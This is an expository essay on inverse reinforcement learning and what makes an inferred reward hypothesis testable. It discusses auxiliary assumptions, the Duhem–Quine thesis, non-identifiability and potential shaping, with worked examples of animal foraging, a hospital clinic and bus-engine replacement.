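# Auxiliary assumptions behind inferred rewards: what makes a reward hypothesis testable

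## How rewards are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an animal or a person finds rewarding from their recorded behaviour. It reverses the problem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the data contain the situations an agent met, the actions it took and the situations that followed, but never the rewards. Any conclusion an analyst draws about those rewards is a reward hypothesis, meaning a claim about which states, outcomes or actions the agent finds rewarding, and how much.

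Tracking software now measures animal movement in great detail, but, as Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, the measurements do not reveal the objectives behind it. Biologists infer rewards to suggest why an animal moved as it did. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) tracked the worm *C. elegans* on a temperature gradient. They inferred that fed worms find their way to a familiar temperature by sensing both the current temperature and how fast it is changing, while starved worms avoid the familiar temperature by sensing only the current temperature.

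Psychologists who study people's rewards use the term "reward" broadly. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), a person's reward function contains both innate incentives and acquired ones, which are outcomes the person was once indifferent to but now treats as ends. In health research, *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) used records of kept and missed appointments at a Brisbane hospital clinic to infer whether patients preferred to see a doctor in person or by video.

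Economists also want to predict what people will do when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data cannot show how buyers would respond to a lower tax. A team of economists inferred car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. A summary of past purchases could not have supported that calculation, but an inferred reward can if it is correct.

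### The parts of the model

Most of this work describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices under uncertainty. The Brisbane clinic is a case small enough to show all the parts of such a model.

A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses. The clinic model has five states. In two of them the patient has an upcoming appointment, either in person or by video, and in the other three the patient has left the clinic through discharge, removal from the list or admission to hospital. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and here patients can attend or miss the appointment. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The *transition dynamics*, written p(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities that taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′. In the clinic model, a patient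 has a 55 per cent chance of leaving the clinic after missing an appointment and a 15 per cent chance after attending one.

IRL estimates the *reward function* r(s, a), which assigns a number to each pair of state and action. Analysts usually restrict its form by choosing *reward features*, the properties of states or actions that reward may depend on, and estimating a weight for each. Snoswell and colleagues gave each of the five states its own weight.

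Rewards also come at different times. For each step of delay, the model multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full worth. The choice of γ matters a good deal over long delays. A reward ten steps away keeps 99 per cent of its worth at γ = 0.999, the clinic study's figure, but only 35 per cent at γ = 0.9.

These pieces combine into the long-run value of an action, which the literature writes as Q:

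Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The long-run value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. V in turn depends on the Q values of later choices, so the equation refers to itself, and a computer solves it by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the values stop changing much. In the standard form, the agent counts rewards indefinitely far ahead, while in a model with a limited *planning horizon* it counts them only for a fixed number of steps.

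If agents always took the action with the highest Q, a single departure from the best action would refute the model, and real behaviour is never so tidy. Analysts therefore add a rule that turns values into probabilities. By far the most common is the *softmax choice rule*:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over every available action b. The number σ sets how noisy the choices are. As σ shrinks towards zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and as it grows the agent comes to choose at random. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives a more useful version:

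log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / σ

So the ratio in which an agent picks two actions depends only on the difference between their values. When the difference equals σ, the agent takes the better action about 73 per cent of the time, and when there is no difference it takes each equally often. An analyst who knows σ and how often the agent takes each action can use the equation to recover the difference in value, which is the first step in inferring reward from behaviour.

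### From the policy back to the reward

Rawat and Rust summarise the forward calculation as π = f(β, r, p), where β is their letter for the discount factor and p stands for what the agent believes about the dynamics. Written out with everything that goes into it, the relation is

policy = f(reward, dynamics, discounting, planning, beliefs)

The forward problem is to compute the left side from the right. IRL tries to infer one of f's inputs, the reward, from its output, with the other inputs held fixed. This restriction dates from the start of the field. Ng and Russell, who gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), tried to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal, and hoped among other things to find the reward that "a natural system" optimises. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian form of the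 method in 2007, defined the task as learning the reward given the dynamics and the behaviour of an expert. The usual method, as summarised in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), assumes that the agent is optimal, apart from some decision noise, with respect to the true dynamics of the task.

Analysts usually find the reward weights by trial and correction. The analyst proposes a set of weights, solves for Q, converts Q into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and calculates how probable the recorded choices are under those weights. The analyst then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst raises a feature's weight if the real agent collects more of it than the simulated agent does, and lowers the weight if the real agent collects less. The search ends when the two agents'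 totals match. The procedure works for models of very different sizes. The clinic study has five weights, while the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, has 360 million parameters.

None of these methods checks the inputs it holds fixed. In the clinic study, the researchers are open about where those inputs came from. Staff who knew the clinic estimated the transition probabilities, and the researchers chose γ = 0.999 to model patients as far-sighted. With these inputs, the inferred weights were −0.71 for a video appointment and −0.76 for one in person, a small but statistically significant preference for video across the 1,026 courses of treatment in the data. The confidence intervals around the weights come from resampling the patients, so they reflect the chance variation in which patients were sampled. They would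 be just as narrow if the staff's estimates of the transition probabilities were badly wrong.

Statements like those about γ and the dynamics are *auxiliary assumptions*, which an analyst needs in addition to the hypothesis under test to derive a prediction from it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, a study of simulated road crossing and overtaking, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that different pairs of reward and planning process can generate the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the reward without assuming something about how the person plans. Inferring the reward requires assumptions about the other inputs too, and even with all of them fixed, more than one reward usually fits a given policy. The need for auxiliary assumptions is an instance of the Duhem–Quine thesis, that no hypothesis can be tested in isolation.

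### The same problem in economics

Economists were inferring rewards from behaviour before the problem had its present name. They call it dynamic discrete choice, and its founding example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied ten years of monthly decisions by Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep or replace each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. The unknown was the cost of running an ageing engine as Zurcher saw it, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down with passengers on board, which company accounts don't record. Rust remarked in a footnote that this was the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to find the best replacement schedule when the costs are known.

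A new engine for the newer buses cost about 25 per cent more than one for the 1975 buses, yet Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust reasoned that running costs presumably climb faster in the newer buses, since otherwise the early replacements would make no sense. The inference is good if Zurcher was minimising costs, but it fails if he was simply more cautious with newer vehicles, and the replacement dates would look the same either way. Rust supported the assumption of cost minimisation by noting that Zurcher had over 20 years' experience in which to learn the job and good reason to want to keep it.

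The two traditions use almost the same mathematics, and Kang proves that under a standard choice of scale their models coincide exactly. In both, the value of a state is

V(s) = σ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

with the sum taken over the available actions, and in both the softmax rule gives the policy. They differ in their account of why behaviour looks random. To an economist, Zurcher always does what seems best, but sees things about each bus that the economist does not, and these private considerations make the choices look like chance from outside. In the most common version of IRL, the agent attaches some value to keeping its choices random. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should, but no record of states and actions can settle the matter, and here it does no harm, since the same reward goes with the same behaviour on either account.

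In Ramachandran and Amir's method, by contrast, the randomness amounts to error, because the agent calculates its values as if it will always choose the best action later but then chooses by softmax. V(s) is therefore the largest Q instead of the formula above, which can change the inferred reward in a problem with several choices in a row.

### A fork with two patches

A small example shows what goes into an inferred reward. An animal at a fork can take one path to a near patch, where it eats after one step, or the other to a far patch, where it eats after three. It cannot turn back, and the visit ends with the meal. Over many visits, an observer finds that the animal takes each path half the time. The observer wants to infer how much the far food is worth to the animal compared with the near food.

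Write r_near and r_far for the two rewards. Nothing else on either path carries any reward, so the long-run values at the fork are just the discounted meals:

Q(near) = γ · r_near

Q(far) = γ³ · r_far

Under the softmax rule an even split means equal values, and so

γ · r_near = γ³ · r_far

which gives r_far / r_near = 1/γ². With γ = 0.9 the ratio is 1/0.81, or about 1.23. The inferred reward hypothesis is that the animal finds the far food 1.23 times as rewarding as the near food, which just makes up for two extra steps of delay.

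Because the split is even, σ drops out of the calculation. If the animal had gone to the near patch on 60 per cent of visits, the answer would also have depended on σ. Taking the near food's worth as the unit, the ratio would be 1.18 with σ at 0.1 and 0.68 with σ at 1, so the observer could not say which food the animal liked better without first settling how noisy its choices are. The example also has only one real choice, so the different ways of computing V all give the same result.

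The observer's data supplied a single number, the even split. The rest of the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Reward attaches to the food and to nothing else. Walking costs the animal no effort, and neither path is more dangerous or more interesting than the other.
- The near path always leads to food in one step and the far path always in three, and the animal had no third option, such as staying where it was.
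- Delay reduces the worth of food by the same proportion at every step, and that proportion is 10 per cent.
- The animal looks at least three steps ahead.
- Nothing after the meal counts, including the chance to get back to the fork sooner from the near patch.
- The animal knows where both patches are, how long each path takes and what it will find there.
- It chooses by the softmax rule, so that an even split reflects equal values and not, say, a habit of alternating.

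## Why a reward hypothesis cannot be tested alone

The Duhem–Quine thesis began as a claim about physics, made by the French physicist and historian of science Pierre Duhem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from that book, Duhem argues that a physicist who tests a proposition derives the prediction from that proposition together with a whole group of theories taken for granted. If the predicted effect fails to appear in the experiment, the physicist declares the proposition false, but the failure shows only that the proposition or at least one of those theories is wrong.

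One of Duhem's examples is an experiment on polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the light in a polarised ray vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two interfering beams should produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. Wiener found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that one can keep Neumann's assumption by giving up the one about kinetic energy and measuring intensity by potential energy instead.

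Duhem treated Léon Foucault's more famous experiment on the speed of light in the same way. Newton's followers held that light consists of fast particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem insisted that this refuted the "system" of emission, not the "hypothesis" of emission. The hypothesis is that light consists of particles, while the system adds Newton's assumptions about the forces that water and air exert on them. A physicist with a failing theory is therefore like a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, and unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

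Duhem did not apply his argument to experiments that use accepted theories without testing them, such as measuring a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb. Much of inverse reinforcement learning also uses its assumptions without testing them. In the Brisbane clinic study, for example, almost any record of attendance would have produced some set of best-fitting weights. Duhem's problem arises when someone uses the inferred reward to predict new behaviour and the prediction fails.

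### Duhem, Quine and two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem thought the problem was unique to physics, because physiologists, for instance, could reason directly from what they saw. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argues in *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory* that Duhem's reasons apply to any science whose laws are mathematical and whose quantities researchers can measure approximately. Models of reward meet both conditions.

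Mongin sorts the statements involved in a test into primary hypotheses, which belong to the theory under investigation; auxiliary hypotheses, which are whatever else the researcher needs to derive the prediction; and the observational record, which reports what happened and can also be wrong. A hypothesis is primary because researchers currently doubt it, so the same statement can be primary in one study and auxiliary in another. For example, an economist who pays people known sums on different dates to find out how impatient they are treats claims about the discount factor as primary and claims about the value of money as auxiliary.

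Mongin states two versions of the thesis. The weak form holds that when a prediction fails, there is no compelling way to decide which of the three groups contains the error. The strong form holds that it is always possible to get the observed result by changing the auxiliary hypotheses and keeping the primary ones. If "compelling" means "required by elementary logic", the weak form is plainly true, and it is interesting for its list of what might be at fault. It also leaves room for reasons other than logic, which Duhem called "good sense". He thought that the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had patched the particle theory for years, would have lacked good sense if he had held out much longer after Foucault's result.

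The strong form comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who took up the argument in 1951. Quine thought that evidence bears on our knowledge as a whole, including mathematics and logic, and that we can keep any statement "come what may" if we change enough of the others. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum and others thought Duhem had implied this too. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, replies that the strong form does not follow from anything Duhem held. Even if no experiment can conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis, there may still be some hypotheses that cannot be saved.

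The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes between holist and contrastive underdetermination. The holist problem, which Duhem raised, is what to blame when a prediction fails. The contrastive problem is which theory to believe when several fit the same data, and it can arise even when no prediction has failed. For example, if someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

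Inferred rewards face both holist and contrastive underdetermination. The contrastive problem arises even when every auxiliary assumption is correct and known, because different rewards can produce the same policy. The holist problem often leads to the contrastive one, because each way of repairing a failed model gives a new combination of reward and assumptions that fits the data. However, as the book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* points out, researchers who can only test hypotheses in groups might still find that only one group fits the data.

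### The argument for rewards

Applied to rewards, Duhem's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A reward function ranks outcomes, not actions.
2. To derive actions from it, an analyst needs assumptions about the reward features, the dynamics, discounting, planning and what the agent knows.
3. So if the agent does not behave as predicted, the mismatch refutes only the conjunction of the reward hypothesis and these assumptions.
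4. Independent evidence often does not settle the assumptions.

If all four are true, behaviour will often fail to show that a reward hypothesis is false, even when it is.

Rewards can sometimes rank actions as well as outcomes. Many models use a reward r(s, a) that depends directly on the action. If an agent cares only about the next moment, or if its choice has no later consequences, the long-run value Q(s, a) equals r(s, a), so the reward function ranks the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an extreme case. An action gets a reward of 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and the analyst assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The model fits perfectly, but its reward function only restates the policy. Even here, the analyst makes an assumption about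 planning by supposing that the agent does not look ahead.

Besides the assumptions already listed, the analyst needs to know which actions were open to the agent and how it turns values into choices. But an assumption doesn't always have to be exact. For example, some predictions hold over a wide range of discount factors, and to make them the analyst needs to assume only that the true discount factor lies in that range.

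The step from a mismatch to the conjunction is elementary logic. If R is the reward hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and O is the prediction, then

(R and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O

and if O is false, at least one of R, A₁, …, Aₙ is false. The softmax rule complicates matters slightly. It gives every action some chance, so no finite record strictly contradicts the model, and "refutes" has to mean "makes very improbable".

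In the fork example, the observer inferred that the far food was worth 1.23 times the near food, based on an even split between the paths and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the observer now predicts another even split over the next 100 visits, but the animal takes the near path on 70 of them. An animal equally likely to choose either path would take the near path at least 70 times in only about one in 25,000 such runs. So something in the model is wrong, but any one of the changes below would raise the predicted share of near visits to 70 per cent. The calculations use the near food's worth as the unit and set the noise σ at 0.1.

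| What the observer changes | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the far food | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.854 |
| Effort of the far path, as valued at the fork | 0 | 0.085 |
| Chance, in the animal's view, that the far patch has food | 100% | 91% |
| Share of visits on which the animal looks only one or two steps ahead | 0% | 40% |
| Share of far visits that the tracking software logs as near | 0% | 40% |

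Only the top row changes the reward hypothesis. The bottom row belongs to Mongin's observational record, and the rest are auxiliary assumptions. Some of the changes are more plausible than others. If tracking software got two far visits in five wrong, someone would probably notice. But the discount factor changes by less than 0.05, and few biologists could claim to know an animal's discount factor that precisely.

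No logical argument can settle the remaining claim, about independent evidence, but astronomy shows what such evidence can do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan. There was no such planet, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. In both cases astronomers could test the auxiliary assumption by looking for the planet with a telescope, without relying on the orbit they were trying to explain.

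Researchers can check some of the assumptions behind an inferred reward without relying on the agent's choices. An experimenter who builds a maze knows where its corridors lead, and a field biologist can time the walk to each patch. Discounting, planning and beliefs are harder to check because they are inside the agent, and researchers infer them largely from the same choices they use to infer its rewards. In the clinic study, the researchers based their estimates of the dynamics on the staff's experience, but they had no comparable source for the discount factor.

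A better experiment can help, up to a point. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from people, cites a proof that an observer can identify a fully rational person's reward function by setting them a suitable series of tasks. Such tasks remove the doubt about the dynamics and much of the contrastive problem, but the assumption that the person plans rationally has to come from elsewhere. How much independent support the assumptions have therefore varies from study to study. Assumptions about the dynamics of a laboratory task have the most, and those about the discounting and beliefs of an animal that researchers have only watched in the wild have the least.

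### How much a reward hypothesis rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is more informative about the world the more it rules out. The *empirical content* of a hypothesis, or of a conjunction of hypotheses, is the set of possible observations it rules out. A reward hypothesis without auxiliary assumptions has no empirical content, because it implies nothing about what the agent will do.

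Analysts are rarely in a position to state every assumption exactly, and rarely willing to leave any of them completely open. Usually they can give a range. Write C(R, A) for the behaviour that the reward hypothesis R rules out given a full set of assumptions A. If the analyst knows only that the truth is somewhere in a collection of such sets, then the content of R is

C(R) = the intersection of C(R, A) over every A in the collection

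An observation counts against a reward hypothesis R only if it conflicts with R under every set of assumptions the analyst still allows. Allowing more sets of assumptions can reduce the range of observations that would count against R, but can never expand it.

Suppose the far food is worth half as much as the near food. With γ at 0.9 and σ at 0.1, this hypothesis predicts that the animal will take the near path on 99.5 per cent of visits, which rules out nearly every other split. If the observer knows only that γ lies between 0 and 1 and that σ is positive, the hypothesis predicts only that the animal will take the near path more than half the time, because the near food is both better and sooner. A long run of visits in which the animal clearly favoured the far path would refute that prediction. An even split would not, because a large enough σ brings the predicted share arbitrarily close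 to half. If the far path might also be enjoyable in itself, by some unknown amount, the hypothesis no longer rules out any split, because a pleasant enough walk would make the animal take the far path arbitrarily often.

### The claim that the agent maximises something

The specific hypothesis that the far food is worth half as much as the near food gains testable content when the observer adds assumptions. The more general claim that the animal maximises *some* reward does not specify the reward, so it rules out only behaviour that no reward could explain.

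Even if an analyst knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the choice rule perfectly, there may be no behaviour that would refute the claim that the agent is acting on some unspecified reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if every action in every state earns the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the agent did. Under the softmax rule, a constant reward implies that the agent will choose every action with equal probability, but a suitable reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some chance.

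Economists have argued over an equivalent statement for decades. In 1981 Lawrence Boland stated the basic premise of neoclassical economics as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize", and argued that its logical form makes it irrefutable. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, shows that this is wrong for the standard theory of consumers. Suppose someone strictly prefers an apple to a pear, finds a pear at least as good as a plum, and finds a plum at least as good as an apple. If they maximise V, then V(apple) > V(pear) ≥ V(plum) ≥ V(apple), which is a contradiction for any V.

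The two results are compatible because they differ in what the reward can depend on. In Mongin's example it depends only on the fruit. The contradiction disappears if the apple can be worth a different amount when the alternative is a pear than when it is a plum. A Markov decision process easily allows this, since each pair of fruits on offer can be a separate state with its own r(s, a). So the open claim has content only if the analyst restricts the reward features, and under the softmax rule the restriction gives an exact prediction. If the reward depends only on the fruit, the choice has no later consequences and σ stays the same, then someone who picks apples over pears 73 per cent of the time, and pears over plums 73 per cent of the time, must pick apples over plums about 88 per cent of the time.

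Biologists have had a similar dispute about foraging. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, argued among other things that nobody can test whether animals are optimal. The usual defence is that biologists assume optimality in order to test specific ideas about what an animal gains and what constrains it, and do not set out to test optimality itself. This defence seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that a specific model can fail without counting against the general claim. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, likewise thought it unclear how tests of particular models bear on the broader question of how far natural selection explains the traits of organisms.

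Computer scientists also use "reward hypothesis" to mean the claim that "All goals can be well thought of in terms of reward maximization", which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses. This claim concerns which goals a designer can express as a reward, not what a particular animal or person wants. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), it holds, under one interpretation, if and only if the preferences that make up the goal satisfy five axioms.

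### Whether any reward can survive any behaviour

Quine's claim that we can keep any statement whatever the evidence has met serious objections as a claim about physics. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* distinguishes two readings of it. On the modest reading, a physicist can always make a theory logically compatible with contrary evidence by dropping the auxiliary assumptions that led to the failed prediction. This is true, but the theory then predicts nothing about the case and loses any past successes that depended on those assumptions. On the ambitious reading, there are always replacement assumptions that, together with the theory, imply what actually happened. Laudan, like Grünbaum before him, objects that nobody has proved that nontrivial replacements always exist. Even if they do, it might still be unreasonable to believe them.

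One could trivially save any theory by adding the assumption "if this theory is true, then what we observed will happen", and no one regards that as a serious defence. But Mongin notes that philosophers have not managed to define what separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Popper required a new auxiliary assumption to make the whole system easier to refute. Mongin finds this too strict, since it would stop a scientist from replacing a false generalisation with a narrower one that might be true.

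In the case of rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that the replacement assumptions exist. They represent everything that turns a person's reward into behaviour, rational or not, as a function p that they call a planner, and they prove that for any reward R and any policy π there is a planner with p(R) = π. One such planner is the function that produces π whatever the reward is. So if the analyst assumes nothing about planning, any reward hypothesis is consistent with any behaviour.

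This is hardly better than the trivial defence in physics, since such a planner ignores the reward and merely restates the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's second construction is harder to dismiss. It starts with any reward and planner that fit the behaviour, reverses the sign of the reward, and has the new planner treat each reward as the old one would have treated its opposite. The behaviour stays the same. For example, an animal that seeks food because it likes food can also be described as hating food and seeking what it hates. The new planner does respond to the reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. If so, we cannot exclude the reversed pair by preferring the simpler explanation. They admit that the measure depends on the programming language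 and that this part of their argument is only semi-formal.

Laudan's distinction between the possible and the reasonable still applies. Physiology and evolution give us good reasons to reject the idea that hungry animals hate food. But those reasons come from outside the record of the animal's choices, and the theorem is about what an observer could infer from that record alone, even with perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. It proves the strong form for an observer who will accept any planner, but leaves open how many rewards would still fit the record if the observer accepted only plausible planners.

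At the fork, whether changing the discount factor can save a wrong reward hypothesis depends on the size of the error. Suppose again that the animal splits its visits evenly and that the observer changes only the discount factor, γ. The ratio of the far food's worth to the near food's must then equal 1/γ². A ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.23 requires γ = 0.82, which is easy to accept. A ratio of 10 requires γ = 0.32, so food would lose about two thirds of its worth with each step of delay. A ratio of one half requires γ = 1.41, which would mean that food becomes more valuable the longer the animal waits for it. For that ratio, a discount factor between 0 and 1 can only bring the prediction close to an even split, and only when γ is so near zero that neither meal is worth much to the animal at the fork.

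## Rewards that no behaviour in one setting can tell apart

An observer who is unsure of the discount factor γ can adjust it to make many wrong reward hypotheses fit an animal's behaviour. Many different rewards would still fit even if the observer knew γ, the dynamics, the noise σ and how the animal plans, and had watched it long enough to know its policy exactly. Such rewards are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in the setting studied. A reward is *identified* if perfect knowledge of the behaviour, given the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

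### A reward for any policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that any policy is optimal for some reward. In their construction, the reward in each state is 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes and −1 for every action it never takes. An agent that follows the policy therefore always gets a total reward of 0, and no policy can get more. The proof works in any environment and for any discount factor.

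The observed policy need not be the only optimal one. If an animal at a fork takes each path half the time, both paths earn 0, so an animal that always went left would do equally well. The observed policy is uniquely optimal under this reward only if the agent always does the same thing in the same state. Even then, behaviour reveals very little about how much the agent wants anything. An animal that always goes right must prefer the right-hand path, but that preference could be slight or very strong.

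Noisy behaviour is more informative, because the softmax rule ties the frequency of each action to the size of the differences in value. Even so, Rawat and Rust give a reward that fits any policy in which every action has some chance:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s)

(They set σ to 1.) We can check that this reward produces π by assuming that the value V(s) of every state is zero. The future then adds nothing, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) and exp(Q(s, a)/σ) = π(a | s). These probabilities sum to 1, so the softmax rule returns π, and V(s) = σ log 1 = 0, as assumed. The equation for V has only one solution, so π is the only policy the agent could follow. This log-policy reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it only restates how often the agent takes each action as how much the agent likes it.

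Counting the unknown numbers, as Rawat and Rust do, shows why so many rewards fit the same behaviour. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The reward contains |S||A| numbers, the dynamics contain |S||A|(|S| − 1), and the discount factor adds one more. With five states and two actions, the observer has to infer 51 numbers from 5. If they already know the dynamics and the discount factor, they still have to infer 10 numbers from 5, and in general they are short by one number per state.

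The missing numbers are the values of the states. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing Q out in full and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy, and V gives the values of the states under that reward. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the policy reflects only the total.

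### Moving reward from one step to another

Subtracting one of these rewards from another shows how they are related. Any two of them differ by a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), averaged over the next state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Adding such a term to a reward is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to give a learning program helpful hints without changing what it should finally learn to do. It works because the extra terms cancel along any path. Starting from s₀, an agent collects in extra reward

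(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel. Shaping therefore changes the agent's total by an amount that depends only on where it started, not on what it does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the corresponding result for softmax agents. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities.

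Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that this is essentially the only ambiguity once the dynamics and discount factor are fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, except that the reward is also undetermined wherever the agent never goes.

A three-state example shows the effect of shaping. An animal at a fork can go left to a patch of berries or right to a patch of nuts, each one step away. It eats what it finds and the visit ends. We assume that γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and the animal goes right on 71 per cent of visits. One explanation is that nuts are worth 2, berries are worth 1 and the animal doesn't care about the walk. The right path is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the left path 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the difference of 0.9 gives a 71 per cent chance of going right.

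Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 at the nut patch and 0 everywhere else adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the reward for taking the right path and subtracts 1 from the reward for eating the nuts. Nuts and berries are now worth the same, but the animal enjoys taking the right path. That path is still worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the animal still takes it 71 per cent of the time.

Now suppose an experimenter reroutes the paths so that the right one leads to the berries and the left one to the nuts, and the animal has learned this. The table gives the predictions of both hypotheses and of the log-policy reward.

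| Reward hypothesis | Berries | Nuts | Left path | Right path | Goes right before the change | Goes right after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts are better | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 29% |
| The right path is pleasant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| Log-policy reward | 0 | 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | 71% | 71% |

The hypotheses make the same predictions about the original fork and opposite predictions about the new one. The log-policy reward makes every state worth zero under any dynamics, so it always predicts that nothing will change, which makes it useless for predicting behaviour in new circumstances.

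Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policy under *all* dynamics. The table is consistent with this because its bonus of 0.9 is for taking the right path, whereas theirs would be for *arriving* at the nuts. When the experimenter reroutes the paths, the bonus for arriving moves to the left path along with the nuts, and the animal goes right 29 per cent of the time, just as if nuts were better. At the original fork, taking the right path and arriving at the nuts always happen together, so no record from there can show which one is rewarded. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for rewards that may depend on the next state. Two such rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if one can be turned into the other by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among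 the possible next states without changing its average.

Some predictions are the same under every equivalent reward, so making them doesn't require finding the true one. Suppose the experimenter leaves the paths alone and improves the berries by an amount worth 1 to the animal. All three rewards in the table then predict an even split. In general, adding the same amounts to two equivalent rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so they remain equivalent as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite recent work by economists on which predictions are unaffected by the choice among equivalent rewards.

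### What makes the reward unique

To get a single answer, the analyst has to supply the missing number for each state from somewhere else. The usual method in economics, which goes back to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is already known. Rawat and Rust call it an anchor action. If a₀ is the anchor, then

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − σ log π(a₀ | s)

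Each state has one such equation and one unknown, V. Because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Once V is known, the earlier formula gives the reward of every other action.

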